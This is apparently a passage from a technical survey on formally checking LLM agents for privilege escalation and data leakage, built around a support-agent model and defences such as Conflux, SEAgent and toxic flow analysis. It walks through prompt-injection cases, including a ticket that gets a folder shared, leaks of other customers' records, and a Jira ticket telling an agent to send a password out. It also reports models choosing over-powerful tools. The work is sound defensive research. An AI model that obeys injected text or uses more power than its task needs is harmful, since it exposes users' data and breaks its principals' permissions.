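| read_record | Returns a customer's record | Sets P |
| share_folder | Gives an e-mail address access to a company folder | Sets E if U is true |
| reply | Sends text to the author of a ticket | Sets L if U and P are true |

The condition on share_folder follows from treating the LLM as an untrusted proposer. Before the agent reads a ticket, only the company's staff can have influenced its calls. Afterwards, the ticket's author may have influenced any call, including one that gives the author access to a folder. The policies are AG ¬E and AG ¬L, meaning that neither an escalation nor a leak ever occurs.

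The checker searches breadth-first, which means that it finds every state one call away before moving on to states two calls away.

| Calls needed | New states (facts that are true) |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | U; P |
| 2 | U and P; U and E |
| 3 | U, P and E; U, P and L |
| 4 | U, P, E and L |

A fifth call reaches no new states, so the search ends. Four facts allow 16 combinations, but only eight are reachable, because E requires U, and L requires both U and P. The agent can violate both policies. The shortest escalation takes two calls, read_ticket and then share_folder. The shortest leak takes three: read_ticket and read_record in either order, then reply.

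The escalation is a confused deputy problem. The stranger has no right to share the folder, but the agent does, and the ticket may have led it to use that right.

The leak is harder to interpret because a routine request can produce the same three calls. If a customer asks when an order will arrive, the agent reads the ticket, reads the customer's record and replies. This leads to the same state as the leak, so the agent will violate AG ¬L whenever it handles a routine request like this.

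Dongol describes a similar problem in which Alice allows her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker can hide the instruction "send your calendar" in an e-mail, or ask for a meeting, and get the same data either way. Dongol argues that the injected instruction isn't a leak, because a genuine request would have revealed just as much.

For the support agent, it matters whose record the agent read, so the company could split P into two facts, one for the ticket author's record and one for anyone else's, and set L only if the second is true. This raises the number of reachable states from eight to 16, but an ordinary reply no longer raises an alarm. The checker still finds a leak in three calls, and the sequence is now a plausible attack, in which a ticket contains instructions to look up another customer and include the details in the reply. A false alarm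 can still occur if the agent read the other record earlier for a good reason and the reply contains nothing from it.

The condition for L also excludes accidental leaks. In the calendar example from Doshi and colleagues, the agent revealed a medical appointment without reading any outsider's text. Similarly, if a staff member asks the support agent to look up a customer and the agent then replies to the wrong ticket without having read it, U is still false, so the model records no leak.

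### How the number of states grows

With four tools, there are 64 sequences of three calls, and two of them produce the leak. There are more than a million sequences of ten calls. They all end in one of the eight states, so instead of trying every sequence, the checker tries each of the four calls once from each state. This takes 32 steps, only ten of which change the state.

Adding facts to the finite model is a greater problem than adding tools, because each fact can double the number of states, while a new tool may add none. If each of the 122 tools in the privilege test described earlier had the same effect as one of these four, the model would still have eight states, with 976 steps to check. Recording separately whether the agent had called each tool would allow about 5 × 10³⁶ combinations.

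Buckley and Schroeder de Witt measured some of this growth in SLED. In one small environment, they increased the number of actions the LLM could propose in its last turn from three to six. The number of steps rose from 2,024 to 2,696, but the number of states stayed at 30.

Counting complete sequences instead of states gave very different results. The count to a depth of three finished within an hour in only three of 12 larger generated environments. One of those three had 20 principals (people or systems that can author information or hold permissions), five inputs for the agent to read and four actions. It had 5.8 million sequences at a depth of three, and the count at a depth of four had passed 158 million when it ran out of time.

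The number of inputs seems to have mattered most. All three environments that finished had five inputs, while the nine that did not had between six and nine, including one with only three principals and three actions. Twelve environments are too few to establish a formula, but the pattern makes sense because each input gives the agent something else to read before every action.

A model checker can search every state of a small model. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, used a model with 340 states and 419 steps to check a system that authorises an agent's subgoals. No state was more than ten steps from the start, and the search found no violation. They then made 13 versions with one deliberate defect each and found a counterexample in every one. This precaution is useful because a model that left out every dangerous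 call would also pass the first search.

Larger tasks are still difficult to verify. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, while a long software task may involve hundreds.

The four-fact model is much easier to check because its facts stay true once they become true, and no call requires a fact to be false. The checker can therefore keep making any call that adds a fact until none does, without exploring different combinations. With a hundred facts, this would take at most a hundred additions. This method no longer works if a call can undo something, for example by revoking a permission or using up an approval like Alice's. The order of calls then matters, and the checker may have to explore many combinations.

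#### Why pruning helps less

SafeChain reduced its example house to 16 states partly by removing every device that could not affect the policy. *TAPInspector* (2021), another home automation checker, uses the dependencies among rules to split its model into smaller parts. Removing irrelevant tools seems at first to work for the support agent too. Only read_ticket and share_folder affect whether an escalation occurs, so the checker can drop the other two tools and search three states.

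But this assumes that customer records contain no untrusted text. If customers can edit their own names or delivery notes, one could put an instruction there. The tool read_record would then set U as well as P, and the checker would have to keep it. The shortest leak would also drop to two calls, read_record and reply.

In a larger agent, the same doubt applies to almost every tool that returns text. The dependency graph would be as dense as the previous section suggested, and following its arrows back from a forbidden effect would remove very little from the model. This is an inference from how agents work, not a measured result. However, *Parasites in the Toolchain* identifies the lack of isolation between an LLM's context and its tools as a root cause of the attacks it describes.

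SafeChain's other method, grouping, should still work. If 50 tools all return untrusted text and do nothing else, they have the same effect on the facts, so the checker can treat them as one tool. The counterexample will then show only the kind of tool involved, and the owner will have to look up which tools are of that kind.

### Whole catalogues, single plans and logs

The support agent's finite model includes its whole tool catalogue and allows calls in any order. A company can check this model before using the agent, and one check covers every task. The check can also find combinations that nobody intended. Live tests in *Parasites in the Toolchain* confirmed 487 tools that bring in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that send data out. These match the three steps of the support agent's leak, and choosing one tool for each step gives about 37 million combinations. Only two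 of the 1,360 servers offered all three capabilities, so checking each server separately would miss nearly all of these chains.

A catalogue model also produces the most false alarms, because it allows calls that make no sense for the task. Some systems check a single plan instead, as *CaMeLoT* does before the agent acts. For a question about an order, the plan might be to read the ticket, read its author's record and reply to the author. This plan doesn't include sharing a folder, so the escalation disappears. If the finite model also distinguishes the author's record from other people's, the alarm about a leak disappears too.

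These results hold only if other software makes the agent follow the plan. In Dongol's model, a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, but the attacker can still insert extra calls unless a monitor blocks them. The source of each argument also matters. If the agent takes the customer number from the ticket text, a stranger can enter someone else's number. Taking it from the ticketing system's record of who opened the ticket would be safer.

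Support agents are harder still because the customer's request is itself untrusted text. The company can prepare plans for common questions, but it can't plan for an unusual request before the agent reads it. Dongol's method excludes agents whose LLM chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare their behaviour with.

*Agentproof* (2026) describes a system that works between these two levels. It extracts a graph of the permitted steps from an agent's workflow software, so nobody has to write a model by hand. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that 55% of the 18 workflows it checked failed a policy requiring human approval. But the method applies only if the developers fixed the workflow in advance.

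Another option is to estimate the steps and their probabilities from logs of what the agent has done, but Baheri and Wei show that such a model can miss a real danger. They collected logs from 4,000 runs of an agent that never took either of two harmful routes through a file system. A model based only on the observed frequencies gave those routes a probability of zero and certified the agent as safe. When an adversary controlled the agent, the agent caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Their method avoids this error by assuming the worst about steps with too little data, but engineers still have to list the possible outcomes of each call. For the support agent, logs would be more useful for deciding which of the catalogue's chains to investigate first than for removing any of them.

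## Detecting multi-step privilege escalation

In the support agent's finite model, a call to share_folder is an escalation if the agent has already read a ticket. SafeChain, the home automation checker, uses a different definition, and the definition affects which chains a checker reports.

### Forbidden states and unauthorised influence

Hsu and colleagues define privilege escalation as an attacker driving the system into an insecure state that it would never reach if every device worked as expected. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt instead define an action as escalating privilege if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for it when it happens.

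Suppose the company adopts the first definition and writes the policy "no outsider has access to a company folder". A staff member asks the agent to share a folder with a contractor, and the agent does so without reading any ticket. Sharing the folder violates the policy, although the staff member was allowed to share it. Under the second definition, the call isn't an escalation, because only the staff member influenced it. It would be an escalation if a stranger's ticket had led the agent to make the same call, even though the folder would end up in the same state.

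The second definition can also be stricter. In the front-door attack, SafeChain's policy fails in round 4, when the door is unlocked and the camera is off. The first escalation under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definition comes earlier, in round 2, when a false GPS reading turns on the camera, even though turning on the camera harms nobody by itself.

A model checker can test for either kind of escalation by checking whether a state where it has occurred is reachable. For the second kind, the state must record who has influenced the agent so far. In the support agent's model, U records this for all outsiders as a group, and E marks when an outsider's influence reaches share_folder.

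The model's definition of influence has to include more than hidden instructions. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a guide in a fake repository, and the commands in it download an attacker's script. The user asked the agent to follow the guide, and nothing in the guide tells the agent to ignore the user, but the attacker still chose what ran on the user's computer. The support agent's model covers such cases because U becomes true whether or not the untrusted text contains an instruction.

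*When Context Gets Root* (2026) uses "privilege escalation" in a different sense, to mean that text from a tool's result gains the authority of a user or system instruction. This can happen, for example, when an agent passes the text to a subagent as a task.

### Permission from every principal

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's defence, Conflux, enforces their definition with software outside the language model. For each action the agent proposes, Conflux collects the set of principals whose information has reached the action or its important arguments, such as the recipient. It permits the action only if the organisation's existing access-control system allows every principal in the set to perform it. Reading another document can add principals to the set but never remove any, so an agent's authority can only shrink or stay the same as it reads.

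Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give the example of Ava, who asks an agent to update a customer record with the status described in a report by Ben. The report determines the new status, but not which tool the agent calls or which record it updates. A defence that refused every argument taken from someone else's document would block this ordinary task. Conflux allows the update if both Ava and Ben have permission to make it and refuses it otherwise, so it doesn't need to decide whether Ben's report contains a malicious instruction.

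An agent can usually use the combined capabilities of all its tools, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains them all. Conflux instead limits the agent to the permissions that all its principals share. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a similar need in chat channels, where an agent acting for a chief financial officer could reveal salaries to everyone present, and notes that there is no standard way to limit the agent to the permissions that all the members share.

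For the support agent, the rule blocks share_folder once the agent has read a stranger's ticket. This also stops some legitimate work, such as when a staff member asks the agent to share a folder with whoever opened a ticket. The agent has to read the ticket to find the address, and the rule then blocks the share because the ticket's author has no permission to share folders. Conflux's design includes a way to lend someone permission for a single action, but this feature is not yet enabled in the running system.

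Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no safe rule can allow more than theirs if it uses only the same set of principals and the same permissions. The company could reduce unnecessary refusals by recording more precisely who influenced each action. The researchers tested this on 351 symbolic cases, without a language model. The task could be completed safely in 208 cases, and 48 were open to attack.

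| Whose permission the rule checks | Safe tasks refused | Vulnerable cases left open |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who may have contributed | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The last row is the ideal, but it requires an exact record of who contributed, which is hard to keep once a language model has combined text from several people.

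### Why the text alone is not enough

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt show why a permission check, with all this record-keeping, is still needed even if a company trains the language model to refuse unauthorised requests or adds a filter that reads the same text as the model.

Two runs of the support agent can have the same user request and the same text in front of the model, including the sentence "Please share the pricing folder with this address", even though a staff member with permission to share the folder wrote that sentence in one run and a stranger wrote it in the other. A deterministic defence that checks only the text has to make the same decision in both runs, so it either lets the stranger get the folder or blocks the staff member. A signature in the text doesn't help, since the stranger can type the staff member's name.

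The proof of this result shows that no such defence can block every unauthorised action and still allow every authorised one. The formal statement is slightly too strong, because it rules out any guarantee that such a defence will never admit an unauthorised action. A defence that refuses everything provides that guarantee, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt themselves observe elsewhere.

If a staff member is allowed to both share and delete a folder, the permission table doesn't show which action they asked for. Determining that still requires a language model or a more explicit request.

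### The five assumptions

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that an agent behind Conflux's rule never escalates privilege, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Every action passes through the check.
2. The record includes everyone whose input influenced the action, even if that input only determined which tool the agent chose.
3. The software applies the rule correctly.
4. The action that runs is the one the software approved, and the software checks the current permissions again just before it runs.
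5. The set of principals is known and contains at least one.

The proof follows a run event by event. Reading a document adds its authors to the set and, by the second assumption, removes nobody. An action goes ahead only if everyone in the set has permission to take it, so no action can meet the definition of escalation. The rule tests for exactly what the definition forbids, so an agent's safety depends mostly on whether the assumptions are true.

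Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider the second assumption the most open to dispute. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as its author, the set omits the attacker. A gateway that holds back some messages can also influence the agent without appearing in the record.

The record also depends on knowing who each principal is, which many MCP servers don't reliably establish. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that servers commonly reuse an authorisation without tying it to the caller who obtained it. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 40.55% exposed tools without authentication. Some of these may be public services that don't need it. But if an unauthenticated server can change something important, its own records can't show who requested the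 change.

### What a clean result covers

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's evaluator, SLED, checks whether a defence prevents escalation in a finite model. The user declares the principals, permissions, data, tools, possible steps, initial state and property to check. SLED then searches breadth-first through every well-formed proposal the language model could make. The search can end in four ways, illustrated here with the support agent.

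| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| No violation in any reachable state | With Conflux's rule in place, the search ends after five states and finds no escalation |
| No violation within the bound | Without the rule, a search limited to one call finds no escalation |
| Counterexample | Without the rule, the agent calls read_ticket and then share_folder |
| The model cannot be evaluated | The model does not define what share_folder does |

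The second outcome is much weaker than the first, since a search limited to one call misses an escalation that takes two. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which also treats the language model as an adversary, states the same condition for its own bounded search. If the model being checked is finite, the user can raise the limit until the search finds no new states, but a large model may exhaust time or memory first.

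Buckley and Schroeder de Witt report that SLED fully searched five small models, each with two or three principals, three to six actions, and 30 or 58 states. It found no violations. Allowing more actions in the language model's last turn, as described earlier, didn't change these results. Two pairs of models differed only in whether they had two or three principals, and the counts of states and steps were identical in each pair. The third principal seems to have made no difference, so the five models amount to about three separate tests.

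A different experiment did produce counterexamples. It used 20 tasks, 12 of which started a further execution whose code could affect the result. When the model omitted that code, SLED reported a possible violation in all 12. When the model included it, SLED found seven safe and found an unsafe branch in the other five, where the researchers had deliberately used a faulty defence. The remaining eight tasks were safe either way. The experiment shows that SLED can find a planted error and that missing code leads to false alarms, but it does not show how often real defences fail.

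No test with a working agent has yet shown that Conflux blocks harmful actions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, but in those runs the agent only read data and never attempted an action that the rule could have blocked.

#### Why testing cannot replace a model

SLED needs a declared model of the defence because observing the defence from outside can't establish how it will behave later. Suppose two filters both block a stranger's first thousand attempts to share a folder, but one allows the next. A tester who stops after a thousand attempts can't tell them apart. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove more generally that no finite number of observations can establish that a defence will always be safe. *PACE* (2026), which presents a defence that blocks or weakens tool calls, reaches a similar conclusion about a property that compares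 whole distributions of behaviour.

A declared model avoids the problem by specifying what the filter does in every state. The verdict then depends on whether the real filter matches the model. Attack tests still help check this, and a single successful attack shows that an agent is unsafe.

### Testing whether the defence matters

Even a complete search can give a meaningless result. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) warns that a successful run of a model checker does not guarantee that the system meets the intended requirement. For example, if the support agent's model leaves out the effect of share_folder, E can never become true, so AG ¬E holds even without a defence.

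Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's second evaluator, SLED-V, includes a test for this. SLED-V works from a structured description of the defence's rules, so it can change one rule at a time. It weakens a guard, which is a condition that must be true before a rule permits a step, and checks the property again. There are three possible classifications:

- **Checked:** the property holds at first, but weakening at least one guard breaks it.
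- **Checked by construction:** the property holds, and weakening any single guard does not break it.
- **Violated at baseline:** the property fails before any change.

For the support agent, the important guard allows share_folder only if the agent hasn't read a stranger's ticket. Removing this guard makes E reachable, so the property counts as checked. In the model with the missing effect, E stays unreachable even without the guard. The property is then checked by construction, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't accept as evidence that the defence works. Zhu and Wang made their 13 deliberately defective versions for much the same reason.

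The test can underrate a defence with overlapping safeguards. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) illustrates the problem using the property that every run contains at least one request. If a run contains several, removing any one of them leaves the property true, although each request contributes to it. Similarly, if the support agent needs both Conflux's permission and a manager's approval to share a folder, removing either safeguard leaves the other in place, so the test would classify the property as checked by construction even though both safeguards work. Removing safeguards in pairs would reveal the overlap, but would require many more checks.

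SLED-V's published results don't yet show much about Conflux. Its reference model has one principal, one action and one yes-or-no permission, so it can't test the main idea of combining several people's permissions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran 11 versions of a model through SLED-V's interpreter and two independent solvers. The three programs agreed on every version, including ten in which the interpreter found a violation. Their agreement makes an error in the solvers' encoding less likely, but doesn't show whether the model resembles a real agent.

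### Escalation as more than the task requires

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action an agent takes outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request.

This definition and Conflux's can classify the same call in opposite ways. If a staff member asks for a summary of a file and the agent also shares a folder, Ji and colleagues count the extra call as an escalation, even if no outsider influenced it. If the staff member asks the agent to share a folder with a ticket's author, the call is necessary and therefore acceptable under their definition, but Conflux would refuse it.

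No program can look up the smallest set of actions for an arbitrary request, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. Their defence, SEAgent, therefore enforces something simpler. It is a mandatory access control framework, so its policies apply to every call, whatever the agent decides. SEAgent labels each tool with what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. While the agent works, SEAgent keeps a graph of which tools, agents and databases have passed information to one another, and it blocks any call that would complete a forbidden path.

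One SEAgent policy forbids a path from unfiltered outside data to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes. With suitable labels, this policy would block share_folder after read_ticket, as the condition for E does. SEAgent applies its policies only at run time, but a model checker could check them in advance.

#### Five routes for an attack

From their formal model of an agent system, Ji and colleagues derive five ways to cause an escalation:

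- a malicious user's own request
- instructions hidden in a tool's results
- instructions planted in a database from which the agent retrieves background text
- messages that persuade one agent to misuse its authority for another, as a confused deputy
- unauthorised calls by an unverified agent from a third party

They also demonstrate an attack on CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. In their example, a homeowner asks the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message that substitutes the attacker's ID. The agent makes exactly the planned calls, but the attacker gets access. Conflux would block this if the attacker had no permission to grant access to the door. It would also block the daughter's genuine message, unless she had that permission herself.

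#### Measured results

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Where it shows a range, the rate varied by category of harm or, for IsolateGPT, by which part of the system read the poisoned text.

| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
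| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, harmful tool calls | 7.19–21.76% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43.32–46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned database | 49.67–80.00% | 3.27–54.55% | 0% |

The zeros show that four fixed policies can cover every attack in two benchmarks if the tools are labelled correctly. An LLM proposed the labels, and people corrected them. One of SEAgent's policies names the e-mail tool, and InjecAgent's data-theft attacks all send the data by e-mail. The policies may not stop new attacks, because SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, whereas Conflux refuses when information is missing.

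SEAgent raised only two false alarms on API-Bank, a benchmark with 214 ordinary tasks. Both were on tasks that used three or more tools, where the false alarm rate was 5.13%. In each case, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false alarms. But anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so the label would also let an attacker's edit reach the same tools.

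There is less evidence for attacks between agents because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them. They tested one scenario, where a third-party web browser agent told a smart lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocked the attack. They didn't test malicious user requests, relying instead on keeping each user's history separate.

### Harm within existing permissions

Checking for privilege escalation doesn't catch an attacker who already has permission for the harmful call. Suppose an employee who is allowed to share folders opens a ticket asking the agent to share one with a competitor. Every principal who influenced the call has permission for it, so Conflux's rule allows it and the checker finds no escalation. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also leave out collusion between people who each have permission.

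The permission itself may be too broad. Conflux's theorem covers kinds of action, so it has the same weakness as the yes-or-no tool permissions discussed earlier. Permission to share folders doesn't restrict which folder the agent shares or with whom. Wei and Xiong propose defining authority by its effects instead, such as which data the agent may disclose and to whom, or how much money it may spend. Conflux checks arguments separately, but only those that someone has marked as relevant to authority. The company could give each folder its own permission, but this would add facts to the finite model.

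A checker also takes its permission table as given. *MCP-38* gives the example of tools for summarising e-mail that can also send or delete it. If the company accidentally lets every customer account share folders, a stranger can obtain a folder by submitting a ticket, without violating the policy. The error is in the table, so someone who knows what the company intended has to find it.

Agents can also use more power than they need even when there is no attacker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven language models on tasks for which a less powerful tool was enough. Most often chose a more powerful one, though the rate was below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Many agents switched to more powerful tools after a few failures instead of trying other limited ones. This is escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition, but not under Conflux's if the user has permission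 for the more powerful tool. The company can prevent it by leaving that tool out of the agent's catalogue for tasks that don't require it.

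## Detecting data leakage across tools

The support agent's policy against leaks, AG ¬L, forbids any path in which the agent reads a ticket and a private record and then sends a reply. A checker can test such a policy by labelling the data and searching for a state in which labelled data has reached an outsider. However, this check can flag a path that reveals nothing private, and it can miss cases where an outsider learns something private without receiving any labelled data.

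A variation on the phone and wristband example from Hsu and colleagues shows that a path from the owner's location to the wristband can be harmless. The phone's volume is still 50 at home and 100 elsewhere, but the wristband now blinks after a missed call if the volume is 50 or less. Anyone monitoring the wristband can learn that the owner is at home. If the limit were 100, the wristband would blink after every missed call and wouldn't reveal whether the owner is home, although the same rules would still connect it to the owner's location.

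The property that separates the two cases is noninterference, which means that changing private data changes nothing an outsider can observe.

### Comparing two runs of a house

An ordinary reachability check can't test noninterference, because no single state violates it. In SafeChain's example house, the television turns on when the occupancy sensor detects someone and off when it detects nobody. An indoor lamp, visible from outside, turns on and off with the television, so it leaks whether someone is home. Neither lamp state is a violation by itself, so detecting the leak requires comparing two runs.

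SafeChain has the owner label each attribute as private, public or other. Here the sensor is private and the lamp is public. The television is "other", because the owner doesn't need to keep it secret and outsiders can't observe it. SafeChain then makes a second copy of the house that differs only in the starting values of its private attributes. Both copies follow the same rules and go through the same changes in their surroundings.

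The combined model is called a product machine, and each of its states is a pair of states, one from each copy. The privacy policy for the lamp becomes AG(lamp in A = lamp in B), which is an ordinary CTL formula. The checker only has to find out whether it can reach a pair in which the lamps differ.

Suppose someone is home in copy A and nobody is home in copy B, and the sensor readings stay the same throughout.

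| Round | Television in A | Television in B | Lamp in A | Lamp in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 1 | On | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | Off | On | Off |

The policy fails in round 2, and the counterexample shows both runs.

The second copy squares the maximum number of states, from 2ᴺ to 4ᴺ for a house with N yes-or-no attributes. The example house would grow from 30,976 states to about 960 million pairs of states. Grouping reduces this to 262,144 pairs. Pruning then leaves only the sensor, the television and the lamp, which have eight states and therefore 64 pairs. In Hsu and colleagues' speed tests, checking for leakage took longer than checking for privilege escalation, but SafeChain still checked 500 rules within five seconds.

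Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it treats a leak of one bit the same as a leak of a hundred. It is also too strict for the support agent, whose routine replies depend on private records. The policy therefore has to specify which private information the agent may reveal, and to whom.

### When the choice of call reveals private data

An agent can leak private data through its choice of action, without sending any of the data. For example, a stranger's ticket might ask the support agent to look up another customer, Dana, then give the stranger access to a folder of public brochures if Dana has an unpaid bill, or reply "Thank you" if not.

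| Dana's record | Calls | What the stranger receives |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bill | read_ticket, read_record, share_folder | Access to the brochures |
| No unpaid bill | read_ticket, read_record, reply | "Thank you" |

Neither result contains any text from the record, but the stranger learns whether Dana has paid. The four-fact model would also miss part of this leak, because share_folder never sets L. To cover it, the company would have to set L after any call whose effects an outsider can see. This can include calls that don't seem to send anything, such as a web search, which may change a website's public visitor statistics (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

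*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that is harder to notice. A scheduling assistant may tell people which times are free, but not why the other times are busy. It offers slot 10 in a run where a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 in a run where that busy slot contains a confidential interview. The same slots are free in both runs, so each offer looks acceptable by itself.

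Their policy is a relaxed form of noninterference. Let h be the private data in a run, D(h) the part of it that the agent may reveal, and o what the agent discloses. For any two runs with the same public inputs, the policy requires that

D(h₁) = D(h₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂.

For the scheduling assistant, D(h) is the list of free and busy slots. The two runs have the same list but different offers, so together they violate the policy. For the support agent, D(h) could include the record of the customer who opened the ticket but no other customer's.

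Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor can't detect any violation of this policy if it sees only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A single run always discloses the same things as itself, so it satisfies the policy when considered alone. A monitor that never flags a compliant run therefore can't flag any run. Developers have to accept false alarms, compare several runs, or prevent the leak in advance, for example by giving the software that writes the offer only the list of free and busy slots.

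Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the scheduling assistant's actions one at a time, with 30 trials per model. Eight models never blocked an action, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, did so in three trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times. Comparing the runs helped the models detect the leak, but the researchers had prepared two runs whose differences exposed it, whereas a company monitoring a real agent sees only the run that happened.

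The leak may also be rare in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no sign of it in 80 runs of the scheduling task. An early analysis reported a difference between the two conditions, but it came from a program that counted a particular word in the replies, and the slots offered were identical. Disclosure therefore has to be defined carefully, or the comparison will include differences that don't reveal any information.

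#### Why a second copy helps less with an agent

SafeChain can compare two copies of a house because the rules determine what each copy does. In an agent's finite model, however, the language model can propose any call at any step. If the two copies could make calls independently, one might send a reply while the other did nothing, and the checker would report a leak even if neither had read anything private. If both had to make the same calls, the checker would miss leaks like the one about Dana's bill.

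A compromise is to let the copies choose differently only after they have read different data. But an untrusted language model could use any private detail to decide its next call, so the checker would report a violation whenever the agent could make a visible call after reading private data. A single copy with labels can already detect this, so for such a model the second copy adds states but no information. The second copy is more useful where ordinary code makes the decisions, as in a tool that chooses between two services according to a customer's record.

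*PACE* describes a similar difficulty. It uses noninterference as a standard but does not claim to achieve it. Comparing two runs requires an adequate model of both, and a tool's code doesn't describe how the agent will choose the tool's inputs.

Labels can cover the choice of tool call as well as the text. *SPA* (2026), which checks an agent's plan before it runs, also labels the context of each step. If the plan makes one call for every item in a private list, each call inherits the list's label even if the call's arguments are public, because an outsider could learn the length of the list by counting the calls.

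Tracking such influences more broadly can produce many false alarms. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its tracker, NeuroTaint, with Costa and colleagues' system, Fides. NeuroTaint caught 37 of 40 leaks in which private or untrusted data affected the agent's decisions, while Fides caught 17. But NeuroTaint also raised false alarms in all 14 harmless control cases, compared with nine for Fides. These cases involved several sources or overlapping topics.

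### A calendar leak with no attacker

Changing L to require only P, instead of both P and U, extends the support agent's model to cover accidents like the calendar agent's disclosure of a medical appointment. The checker then reaches nine states instead of eight, and the shortest leak takes two calls, read_record and reply.

Doshi and colleagues used Alloy to check for accidental data leaks across tools. Their model describes the steps of a run, the tools and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and trust. They define a leak as private data reaching a tool call that isn't authorised to receive it.

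They wrote two policies for the calendar agent:

- An e-mail must not contain anything private to people other than its recipient, and information derived from private data must be at least as restricted as the original.
- After every change to an event, the agent must send one e-mail to each attendee.

The agent could satisfy the privacy policy by sending no e-mail, but it would then violate the notification policy.

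Alloy's bounded search found a leak when no policy was in force. After Doshi and colleagues added the policies, along with steps such as asking the user to confirm a disclosure, the search found no leaks. It still found acceptable traces in which the agent created an event, moved it and notified the participants.

The five-page paper doesn't give the maximum trace length, the model size or the search time. The demonstration was small and didn't use a language model, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would enforce the policies on a real agent. The result also assumes that someone has correctly labelled the appointment as private. If a user approves an e-mail without reading it, the disclosure still counts as authorised in the formal model.

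Labels on individual tool results can miss leaks that come from combining results. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies agents that, without any attacker involved, combine several tool results into a sensitive conclusion the user's task didn't require. Under the usual rule for combining labels, the conclusion is public if every result is public. Checking noninterference also misses the leak, since no private input has changed. Someone has to anticipate the conclusion and add a policy about it.

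Other leaks build up gradually, and a finite model can handle these if it records a running total. Pandey and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited total. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's purpose still left 20 violations. A guard that tracked the total prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs.

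### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), a research group within the security company Snyk, takes a simpler approach called toxic flow analysis. It looks for combinations of tools that would let an attacker steal data, without building a full model of what the agent can do. According to Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the analysis first builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls, recording how trustworthy each tool is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then looks for dangerous sequences and scores each one.

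Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines a data leak toxic flow by the three parts of the "lethal trifecta": a tool that returns untrusted content, one that reads private data and one that can send information out. A single tool may fill all three roles. In an example from Snyk, an agent could read tickets in the project tracker Jira, open local files and make web requests. An attacker could write a ticket instructing the agent to find a password in a file and send it to the attacker's server in the address of a web request.

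Under the three-part definition, an agent has a toxic flow if every role has at least one tool that can fill it, and adding more tools can't remove the flow. It is therefore enough to list the tools that can fill each role, although Invariant Labs argues that a security analysis has to consider every possible combination of an agent's tools.

Toxic flow analysis and model checking both find the leak in the support agent's four-tool model, because read_ticket, read_record and reply fill the three roles and nothing prevents the agent from calling them in that order. Their results can differ once the company adds a guard, such as a rule that blocks reply after the agent has read another customer's record. If the model includes the guard, a model checker can confirm that the leak is no longer reachable. A graph that describes only the tools would still show a toxic flow, because the agent still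 has all three.

Toxic flow analysis also produces a ranked list of warnings, not a guarantee that covers every sequence in a model. Invariant Labs and Snyk don't explain how they calculate the scores, so it is hard to know what a low score rules out.

Neither company has published a false alarm rate or a miss rate for detecting toxic flows from these descriptions. The analysis first appeared in the scanner MCP-scan, now called Agent Scan. According to Snyk's documentation, the scanner retrieves the tools' names and descriptions from their servers. Errors in the descriptions could therefore cause both false alarms and misses.

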